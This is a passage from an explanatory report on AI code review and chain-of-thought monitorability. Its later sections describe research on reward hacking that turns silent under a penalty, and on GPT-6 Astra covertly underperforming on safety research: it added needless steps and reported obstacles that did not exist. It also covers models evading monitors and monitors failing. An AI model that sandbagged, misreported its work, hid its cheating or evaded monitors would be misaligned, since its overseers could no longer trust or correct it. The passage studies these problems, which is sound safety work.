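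This is the best evidence so far for using a second model in code review, because the two-model team did not have a larger budget. The advantage is modest, though, and could be fragile. If the 219 changes contained 100 critical bugs in total, the difference would be five bugs, and a slightly different definition of "critical" might change it. The list of known faults omits any that people, tools and models all missed, so the test can't measure blind spots the two models share. The code is also public, so either model may have seen some of the later corrections in training. GitHub sells the product and used the same benchmark to design it.

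Repeated runs also helped. In a live experiment with the cheapest version of its reviewer, GitHub combined several independent runs into one review. Recall rose by 13.6% relative to the old single reviewer, and the cost per review fell by 8%. The second model's advantage in recall on ReviewBench was about 8%, also in relative terms. The two recall figures aren't strictly comparable, because GitHub estimates recall in live use from how much human review is still needed afterwards. But they suggest that a team that runs one reviewer once could gain a good deal from repeated runs before paying a second company.

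GitHub now sells three versions.

| Version | Reviewers | Filter | Issues caught (estimate) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | four | vote | 57% | $0.19 |
| Balanced | three | a further AI reviewer | 61% | $1.18 |
| Max | eight, from three models | a further AI reviewer | 67% | $7.90 |

Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and catches ten percentage points more of the faults. The versions differ in the number of reviewers, the models and the filter, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from using a variety of models. GitHub also tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews and the other two versions on 1.4 million pull requests, including some from outside the company.

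DoorDash, the delivery company, compared combinations of a "scout" model and a reviewing model on 105 cases, giving a critical fault eight times the weight of a minor one. A scout from the Chinese Kimi line with Claude Fable 5 as the reviewer had the highest weighted recall, ahead of the all-Claude pair that DoorDash uses in production. The all-Claude pair found 53.6% of faults by weight, compared with 30.7% for GPT-5.5 without a scout. The all-Claude pair used a different reviewer from Fable 5, so the top result may be due to Fable 5's ability rather than to mixing model families.

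### Anthropic's review process

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in letting its own model check its own code. Wang describes the path of a typical change to Claude Code:

1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent reviews the edits in a fresh context.
2. Once there is a pull request, ordinary programs test the code on several operating systems and check it for formal mistakes. A failure blocks the merge.
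3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each bug they report. A separate pass looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review also blocks the merge.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two people.
5. The checks run again on the latest version of the shared code, in case two changes that work separately break something together.
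6. Anthropic's employees usually try the new feature first. It is behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off without a new release. Other users get it gradually.
7. The author and an engineer on call watch for trouble, and they can switch the feature off or revert the change.

@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* gives examples of the risk levels. Changes to documentation or wording need no human approval if they pass the automatic reviews. An ordinary product change needs one person, and the riskiest code needs two. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents.

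From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, or 50. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, it would have reverted 60. The total number of faulty changes can therefore rise even when the share falls sharply.

The figures also can't show that Claude is a good judge of its own code. Tests, flags, gradual release and human approvals all affect the revert rate. When engineers turn off a flag or repair a fault with another change, there may be no revert to count. If Claude misses the same fault when writing and checking the code, the fault leads to a revert only after somebody else runs into it. Without a similar team that used a second model over the same months, nobody knows whether using one would have lowered the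 revert rate further.

Some evidence suggests that the reviews find real problems. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% once the AI reviewers were at work. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, whereas at GitHub, even in the Balanced version, only 75% of comments pointed to real issues. But Anthropic's rate of false alarms could be well above 1%, because an engineer in a hurry may accept a doubtful suggestion or ignore it without marking it.

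More review isn't always better. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

### A developer's log of second opinions

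In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a developer who blogs as paddo objects that five votes from the same model are not independent, and points out that Anthropic's account never mentions a model from another company.

paddo has small experiments to support this. When Claude Opus made one particular change to a real program four times, it failed the same two tests every time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another task, GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four attempts, at four different levels of effort. Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. These errors are specific to a model and repeatable, which is the situation in which a second model helps and further runs of the first do not. But on one change, no model from any company passed.

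The post's best-known figures come from five weeks of logs. After Claude has reviewed a change, paddo has Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), Grok or Gemini review it again. Claude then checks their findings and discards the ones it considers false. The logs contain 51 such second reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed:

- 45 of them found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed.
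- 29 of them found at least one serious bug.
- About a quarter of all the findings were wrong.

The 29 reviews reported 44 serious bugs in only about ten changes, and 12 of the reviews were of one large pull request. The bugs do sound serious. One would have let a user read another user's files, and another would have let any web page shut down a program on the developer's computer.

paddo calls the record a signal and not a benchmark, and lists several reasons for caution. Claude had reviewed at only medium effort. Some of the code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs may be new ones that Claude never had a chance to catch. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, with only spot checks.

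The log also lacks the most important comparison, a second review of the same changes by Claude. GitHub's repeated runs show that any fresh review finds something the previous one missed. No outsider confirmed the bugs either. Claude judged the other models' findings, so it may have rejected real faults it couldn't recognise, in which case the log undercounts them.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* included reviewers that were the same model as the generator, but its totals weren't comparable. GitHub's test at equal cost is therefore more informative for code.

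### One change under both arrangements

An invented change makes it easier to see which faults each arrangement can miss. Suppose an online shop wants customers to be able to cancel an order and get back the voucher they paid with. Claude writes this function:

```python
def cancel(order, customer):
    if order.status != "cancelled":
        refund(order)
        customer.vouchers.append(order.voucher)
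        order.status = "cancelled"
```

Unless the order is already cancelled, the function refunds the money, adds the voucher to the customer's account and marks the order as cancelled.

An old test checks that customers can't cancel an order once the parcel has left the warehouse. The new function fails this test because it accepts any order whose status isn't "cancelled", including "dispatched" orders. Without needing a second model, Claude changes the condition to accept only "paid" orders, and the test passes.

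Four faults remain:

- **Empty voucher.** If the customer paid without a voucher, the function adds an empty one to the account.
- **Warehouse.** The function never tells the warehouse program to put the goods back on sale.
- **Double click.** The refund takes a second or two. If the customer presses the button again in that time, the order still counts as paid. The payment company ignores the duplicate refund, but the customer gets two vouchers.
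- **Apology vouchers.** The managers once agreed that a voucher given as an apology is good for one order only. Nobody wrote this down.

Suppose Claude and a GPT model can both detect the empty voucher, only Claude can detect the warehouse fault, only GPT can detect the double click, and neither can detect the fault with apology vouchers. Suppose also that each run has an independent 30% chance of reporting a given fault that the model can detect. The chance that at least one of n such runs reports the fault is then 1 − 0.7ⁿ. The table compares teams of four reviewers. In the last column, the system publishes a finding only if at least two of the four report it.

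| Fault | Four Claude runs | Two Claude, two GPT | Two Claude, two GPT, with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty voucher | 76% | 76% | 35% |
| Warehouse | 76% | 51% | 9% |
| Double click | 0% | 51% | 9% |
| Apology vouchers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without a vote, the mixed team finds 1.8 of the four faults on average and the Claude team finds 1.5. The mixed team can also find the double-click fault, but it is more likely to miss the warehouse fault because it has only two Claude runs left.

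The vote reverses the order, with the mixed team finding about 0.5 faults on average and four Claude runs under the same rule finding about 0.7. A fault that only one model can find now counts only if both of that model's runs report it, so the vote removes much of the benefit of adding a second model. GitHub's Lite version has this weakness in principle, since a bug that only one reviewer finds can fall below the threshold. The numbers here are invented, and the loss in a real system would depend on how much the models' findings overlap.

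A better filter is to have other reviewers examine each fault that one reviewer reports, as happens in Anthropic's process and GitHub's two more expensive versions. A Claude agent that would never have thought of the double click may well confirm it when another reviewer describes it, because it only has to imagine two requests arriving a second apart. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app would crash when a product was missing, but the additional reviewer found a separate file that already handled the case.

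In the all-Claude arrangement, however, nobody reports the double-click fault, so there is nothing to vote on. It is most likely to be found after the merge. If employees try the feature first, one of them may click twice and notice the extra voucher. The warehouse fault is less visible and could go unnoticed until somebody counts the stock.

Once the mixed team finds the double-click bug, somebody has to repair it, and the repair can introduce a new bug. Claude might move the last line of the function to the top, so that the order counts as cancelled before the refund begins. That stops the second voucher, but if the refund then fails, the customer has a cancelled order and no money, and pressing the button again does nothing. The new version therefore needs another review. paddo suspects that earlier repairs introduced some of the bugs in the longest series of reviews.

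Neither arrangement finds the fault with the apology vouchers, because spotting it takes unwritten knowledge. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, the programmer Danjou no longer reads changes line by line and lets a group of AI agents look for bugs, although they share a base model and therefore blind spots. Danjou argues that the generator has to get everything right at once, while a reviewer only has to raise one suspicion worth a second look. Danjou still makes a final pass for things the agents could not have known, such as that a customer left over an earlier version of the feature, and regards this knowledge as the main thing a human reviewer still contributes.

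The person making that pass would catch the fault with the apology vouchers only if they knew what the managers had agreed. A second model wouldn't know either, but the shop could easily write the rule down where both models can read it.

### Does anyone still understand the code?

Wang writes that code review is meant both to find faults before users do and to spread knowledge of the code through the team. A colleague who reads the voucher function learns how cancellation works, whether or not the function has a bug. An AI review doesn't spread that knowledge unless a person reads the review.

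Human review was already becoming less common at the company that He and colleagues studied. Almost a third of pull requests received no human review, and people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment. Some of those reviewers surely read the code, but their approval doesn't prove that they could explain it.

Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent on the Claude Code team often fixes what a reviewer has flagged before the programmer gets back to the pull request. This saves the programmer an interruption, but the programmer may never think through the double click, the kind of problem that teaches people how the system behaves.

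Anthropic seems to accept this. InfoQ reports that the company says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the Claude Code codebase. The same was probably true of most large programs before AI, since no single person knows all of an operating system. But someone had written each part and could explain why it worked as it did, whereas there may be no such person for AI-written code.

Research is divided on whether this harms developers, and He and colleagues cite studies on both sides. *More Code, Less Understanding?* by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) found that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding and their sense of owning the code. *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment by Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2026), had developers extend code that other people had written with AI, and found no loss of maintainability.

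Both results may be right. A newcomer can often add a feature to tidy code without knowing why the original team built it that way, and a team can lose that knowledge even if every function is easy to read. The experiment also covered code that people had written with AI, so it is weaker evidence about programs in which agents wrote, reviewed and repaired nearly everything.

According to He and colleagues, the ability to evaluate and correct AI output is concentrated among experienced developers, and long reliance on AI can erode it. These developers gained much of their judgement by writing code and reading other people's. If junior programmers do less of both, a company may find it harder to replace the people who must still approve its riskiest changes.

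A second model doesn't solve this, but reviewers could push for code that people can follow. Anthropic's process gives them little reason to. According to @IT, it drops findings that concern only style or tidying up, although many engineers first run a separate tool to simplify the edits. Cloudflare does have reviewers for code quality and documentation. None of these companies describes anything like Kirchner and colleagues' weak checker, which would reject a change because a less capable reader couldn't follow it.

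Reverting a faulty change doesn't require much understanding of the code, which is part of the appeal of Anthropic's approach, but cleaning up afterwards often does. If the shop turns off its cancellation feature, some customers will still have two vouchers and others will already have spent both. Somebody then has to work out from the code and the records which vouchers were duplicates. The shop could ask a model to do this, but a person would have to understand the function to know whether the model's list was right.

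## Can another model or a person follow a model's chain of thought?

A reviewer can find the double-click bug from the code alone. But suppose Claude had deleted the old test for dispatched orders, so that its function passed all the remaining tests. The edits would show that the test was gone, but not whether Claude had removed it as outdated or to avoid failing it. The chain of thought might show the reason, if Claude had written it down and someone else could read it.

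These conditions can fail separately. A model may write a lot that nobody else understands, or write clearly but leave out what an observer is looking for.

### Unreadable reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

Jozdien's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) is a much-discussed report of the first problem. One of its experiments scored how hard DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was to read on questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. The average illegibility score was 4.30, and 29.4% of the chains of thought scored above 7.

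That result has not held up well. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports a re-run with the same code, changing only the company that hosted the model. The average fell to 2.30, and no text scored above 5. Both hosts apparently stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision can't easily explain the difference. Another researcher commented under the write-up that they had also struggled to reproduce the result.

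Some of the unreadable text may therefore have come from how one company ran the model, not from DeepSeek's training. Training can still produce unreadable reasoning, as it did with Kirchner and colleagues' baseline generator. But a score for a single hosted copy is weak evidence about the model itself, so anyone who repeats such a test should use more than one host.

### Scoring legibility and coverage

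*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a cheaper way to monitor both problems. A language model scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether the user who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. The table applies this rubric to three invented chains of thought for the Shawna problem.

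| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45 | 4 | 4 |
| The same sentence in Base64, an encoding that looks like random characters | 0 | 4 |
| This needs careful thought. The father is 45 | 4 | 0 |

The encoded version gets full marks for coverage because decoding it recovers every step. A text in a different language from the question also loses marks for legibility, on the assumption that the person who asked will be the first to read it.

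The Shawna problem would be too easy for the real test. A model can solve it without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may only be a justification added afterwards. Emmons and colleagues therefore use problems hard enough that they expect the model to need its written steps. They score only the attempts that reached the right answer, because a confused model would otherwise look like one that was hard to monitor. They don't deduct marks for long-windedness or wrong turns, as long as the reasoning that mattered is present and understandable.

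The researchers first tested the scoring on a chemistry problem by gradually replacing the explanation with flowery language and then nonsense, or by removing more and more of the derivation. They adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched their own. Next they damaged a larger set of real chains of thought, for example by encoding them, translating them into an invented language or deleting an important step. Making the text harder to read lowered the legibility score to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, while deletions lowered the coverage score and often left legibility unchanged.

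The five models they then tested did very well.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No chain of thought scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. The faults were mostly repetition and tangled structure, though DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched into Chinese. R1's high score is more consistent with the re-run of Jozdien's experiment than with the original, although the two tests used different graders and different sets of questions.

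The scorer was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has to estimate what a less capable reader would find difficult. A strong model may fill in a missing step and not mark the text down for it. Switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results, but that is another Gemini model. GPT-OSS-120B got nearly full marks here but came eleventh of twelve when Roytburg and colleagues measured how much a model's reasoning helped much weaker models. Both results can be true, because each sentence of a text may be readable while the steps between them are too large for a weak reader.

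### Giving the reasoning to another model

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses arithmetic word problems to test directly whether another model can follow a model's reasoning, rather than asking anyone to estimate its readability. The researchers cut the reasoning off before the answer, hide the original problem, and ask the other model to predict the answer it was leading to. If the reasoning gives the cost of some tickets as 36 dollars and breaks off while subtracting that from 50, a model that can follow it will predict 14.

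The researchers run the same test with the model that wrote the text, and call this self-legibility. If that model can predict the answer from its own text and an equally able model can't, the text probably contains something that only its writer can use.

Roytburg and colleagues gave cut-off reasoning to weaker models because a developer who monitors everything a model writes will want a cheap monitor. The choice of reader also affects the result, because a strong model may solve the rest of the problem on its own.

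### Catching misconduct and penalising it

Spotting misconduct can be easier than following a solution. In 2025, OpenAI used GPT-4o to read the chains of thought of a more capable model that was training on programming tasks. In one case the model wrote that the tests checked only a particular function and that a real solution would be hard, then considered making a verification function always return "true". GPT-4o didn't need to be able to solve the task to recognise this as cheating, because the stronger model had written it in plain English.

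OpenAI tried lowering the reward whenever the monitor found such a passage, and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. To see why, suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 20% of the time, cheating always passes, and the developer subtracts one point if the chain of thought mentions cheating.

| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
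| Honest attempt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheating and writing about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating silently | 1 | 1 |

Hiding the plan to cheat gains the model nothing until the penalty is introduced, after which silent cheating earns far more reward than any other behaviour. The model would gain little by cheating if its honest attempts almost always succeeded, so the danger is greatest on tasks that are too hard for it.

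Google has since published figures on the same effect in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, in which the reward put pressure on the chain of thought. Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by a relative 26%, while words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. When Google hid the reasoning from the grader in a comparable run, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. This comparison makes the result persuasive, although it rests on one small run. Nearly two thirds of the cheating was still visible in the text at the end, so a monitor would have kept some of its use.

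OpenAI aims to keep the chain of thought away from the automated graders that assign rewards in reinforcement learning, because rewarding the model when a monitor flags nothing would train it to avoid being flagged. The monitor can still read the chain of thought, but its findings don't affect what the model learns.

OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Hiding chains of thought from graders also can't remove every indirect pressure on them. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a habit that training rewards in one may spread to the other.

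Rewarding a model for what it writes in its chain of thought need not make its reasoning harder to monitor. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a framework that considers whether the reward for the reasoning text supports or conflicts with the reward for the output. In one test task, a model has to keep track of a series of coin flips. A reward for writing down the state after each flip would help the model get the final state right, so the two rewards support each other. A penalty for mentioning coins would force it to track the state silently to earn the reward for a correct answer. The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on this task and on one about planting a backdoor in code, and the framework predicted how monitorable the models' reasoning would be.

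Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, go further and reward the chain of thought for being informative about the output. Their measure is mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. If four outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits. If reading the chain of thought leaves only one possible output, the text has supplied both bits. If the text contains only a promise to think carefully, the uncertainty stays at two bits.

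This reward needs no monitor and no labels of good or bad behaviour, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, in one case by training against a monitor, and all three improved. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that hadn't first been altered in this way. In principle, though, a private code can be as informative as plain English to a reader who knows it. Because the reward is only for information, something else has to keep the reasoning readable, such as the habits of ordinary language that the model starts with.

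### How to measure monitorability

Developers need a way to test whether a training method has harmed monitorability without waiting for misconduct. *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's main work on the subject, proposes three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and check whether a monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to identify how the model reached its result. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to identify a feature of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

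Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of these tests and the code for the metric, g-mean². The name stands for the square of a geometric mean, which for two rates is just their product:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases it leaves alone)

A monitor that flags 80% of the misconduct and leaves 90% of the innocent cases alone scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The one that flags nothing would still score well on plain accuracy, because misconduct is usually rare.

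*Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning generally caught more than looking only at what the model did. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them, also improved the results. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents chain-of-thought monitoring as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

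A developer may be able to trade computing power for some monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's earlier research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which adds up for a company that answers millions of requests. This tradeoff resembles the legibility tax, except that the developer uses more computation instead of losing accuracy.

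The hint tests also show how incomplete a chain of thought can be. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers ran them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed a hint, the models often invented justifications for them.

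Exame qualifies this with a finding by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of naming the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. But reasoning shaped by a hint is little help to someone checking whether the model used it, unless the reasoning gives some sign of the hint.

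### How far models can control their reasoning

A model that habitually leaves things out of its chain of thought is less worrying than one that can do so on demand. If a model can shape its chain of thought whenever it has a reason to, an observer who sees no plan there can't treat that as evidence that the model has none. In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at several universities published tests for this ability, which they call controllability. In these tests, a model must solve a problem while following a rule about its reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question.

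The press accounts agree that the models tested, about 13 in all, were bad at controlling their own reasoning, but they report different success rates. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a range from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives the same minimum but a maximum of about 15.4%. The accounts also give different numbers of tasks, more than 14,000 and more than 13,000, so they may be describing different versions of the study, and the maximum remains uncertain.

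The models found it much easier to control their final answers than their chains of thought, with success rates of 37.8% to 69.3% for final answers, according to The Decoder. When GPT-5.2 was told not to write "XOR", it used the word several times in its reasoning, remarked on the mistake there, and then used the word four more times. The models had less control over their reasoning when the chains of thought were longer or the problems were harder. Telling them that someone was monitoring them increased control by at most four percentage points.

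OpenAI regarded the low scores as good news, but later models from OpenAI and a competitor have made the situation less reassuring. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, stronger than any other current model when he wrote in October. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the tests didn't exist yet.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company says that monitorability has decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the controllability figures for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

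| Model | Followed the instruction about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The earlier score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking isn't comparable with the three figures in the table because it came from much longer texts, where control is harder. Those three figures are for texts of similar length, and their rise from under 2% to over 60% is hard to explain by details of the test.

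When OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote far less of it. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only actions and no chain of thought. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on a test, and sometimes complete an act of sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

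Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is reassuring, but a model that writes fewer incriminating things will draw fewer flags from any monitor that relies on its reasoning, whether or not it behaves better.

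Tests can also miss reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) tracks how often the model reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming. This measure covers only written reasoning, and OpenAI revised this part of the card six days after publication to make that limitation more prominent.

In a later case, which involved no instructions to evade, OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was doing poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. thezvi quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On matched programming tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described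 as capabilities work. In most of the sessions the researchers had noticed, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misaligned.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that this was strategic. The model may find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly. If that is right, it may often have had no plan to write in its chain of thought. The chain of thought occasionally showed a decision to underperform, but the researchers first noticed the problem in Astra's actions during its sessions, and then built the matched tasks to test for it.

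According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitors in some tests.

### When the monitor comes from the same family

Exame also describes an experiment in which the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of a security simulation where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

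The monitor did worse with more evidence, whereas *Monitoring Monitorability* generally found the opposite. The monitor may have accepted a persuasive explanation for actions it would have found suspicious on their own, much as the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong answers with good arguments. The institute says another possible cause is that models of the same family share blind spots. According to Exame, OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop, so the figures are a reason for concern but not a reliable estimate of the rate.

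Running another developer's monitor on the same records would help distinguish the two explanations. If that monitor also missed more violations after reading the reasoning, the text would be misleading in general. Otherwise, the shared model family would be the more likely cause. The institute could not run this test because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute says the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

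*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers allow outside access and publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misconduct a monitor detects, and how much better monitoring works with the reasoning than without it. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four. The fourth indicator would have shown the drop in the British test as a negative number.

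### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Everyone agrees that Astra is harder to monitor, but they disagree about why. An ordinary language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. It could then do more steps without writing them down, and an observer would see fewer of them.

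Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* connects the debate to a report in The Information. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes how safety researchers quickly took up the issue because Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, OpenAI is confident that the architecture was not the cause. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI denies that either recurrent depth or pressure on the chain of thought was responsible, and includes a critic's doubts.

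Some of the people involved had co-written the original warning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). The position paper, which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper and has now warned against a race into unmonitorability. The Next Web notes that under a European code of practice, the monitorability reports the paper asked for are filed with the EU's AI Office.

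OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, covers models from GPT-5 to Astra and examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. It uses two indirect measures, controllability and how well a model solves problems without any chain of thought.

- **Pretraining.** Models with lower perplexity before further training were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 8 means that it is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.
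- **Architecture.** Some changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought.
- **Reinforcement learning.** This can increase controllability.
- **Model-generated data.** This can increase controllability too.

The second finding makes the critics' mechanism more plausible, but it doesn't show that such a change caused Astra's decline. Better pretraining alone would tend to have the same effect. Settling the question would require comparing two models that differ only in architecture, which outsiders don't have.

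The evidence for the third finding is mixed. In The Decoder's account of the March study, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made models more than ten times worse at controlling their reasoning. The November study found that reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect. The kind of task may matter. Training on mathematics rewards whatever reasoning gets the answer, while training on long lists of instructions may teach a model to follow instructions in its reasoning too.

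OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, and Inc. Russia reports that in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Even so, OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

### Writing less or writing privately

Reasoning that others can't follow has two main explanations. A more capable model may need to write less, just as an experienced accountant skips steps a trainee has to write down. Or training may reward text that is useful only to the model.

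A terse note in a chain of thought may summarize work the model did without writing it out, or it may be a private shorthand that the model relies on. The two can look alike to a reader, but experiments that change the text could tell them apart.

| Experiment | If the model needs to write less | If the text is private |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from writing a chain of thought | Accuracy barely falls | Accuracy falls sharply |
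| Replace the odd passages with a plain paraphrase and let the model continue | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |
| Have the author and an equally capable model predict the answer from the cut-off text alone | Both do badly | The author does much better |

A model may do worse after any interruption in an unfamiliar style, so the researchers should also paraphrase some ordinary passages as a control and compare the drops in performance. They also have to give old and new models the same problems. But Astra may not need written steps on a problem where GPT-5 did, and then only a harder problem would show whether the reasoning Astra has to write out is still readable.

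A commenter on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* expects experiments to give seemingly contradictory results for a while. In one, a model might produce gibberish without using it. In another, it might use the gibberish but do just as well with plain words, and in a third, it might fail without the gibberish. All three could be stages of one process, in which a model picks up odd text by accident and gradually learns to use it.

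For the newest models, the evidence favours the first explanation. OpenAI directly measured better reasoning without a chain of thought, and in some tests Astra wrote little or no reasoning. The evidence for private text is older, and it is weaker now that others have had trouble reproducing the R1 result. OpenAI also found no hidden messages in Astra's reasoning. But brevity can't fully explain why Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because The Stack quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was significantly less monitorable across most output lengths. Astra's greater control over its reasoning could account for some of the difference, and so could a habit of writing about the task and leaving out the motive.

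The remedy depends on why the chain of thought is hard to follow. If the model writes its reasoning in a form others can't understand, a developer could translate it or train the model to keep it informative. If the model doesn't write its reasoning down, there is nothing to translate. The developer would then have to use a smaller model that still needs to write out its steps, or monitor the model's actions and the activity inside its network.
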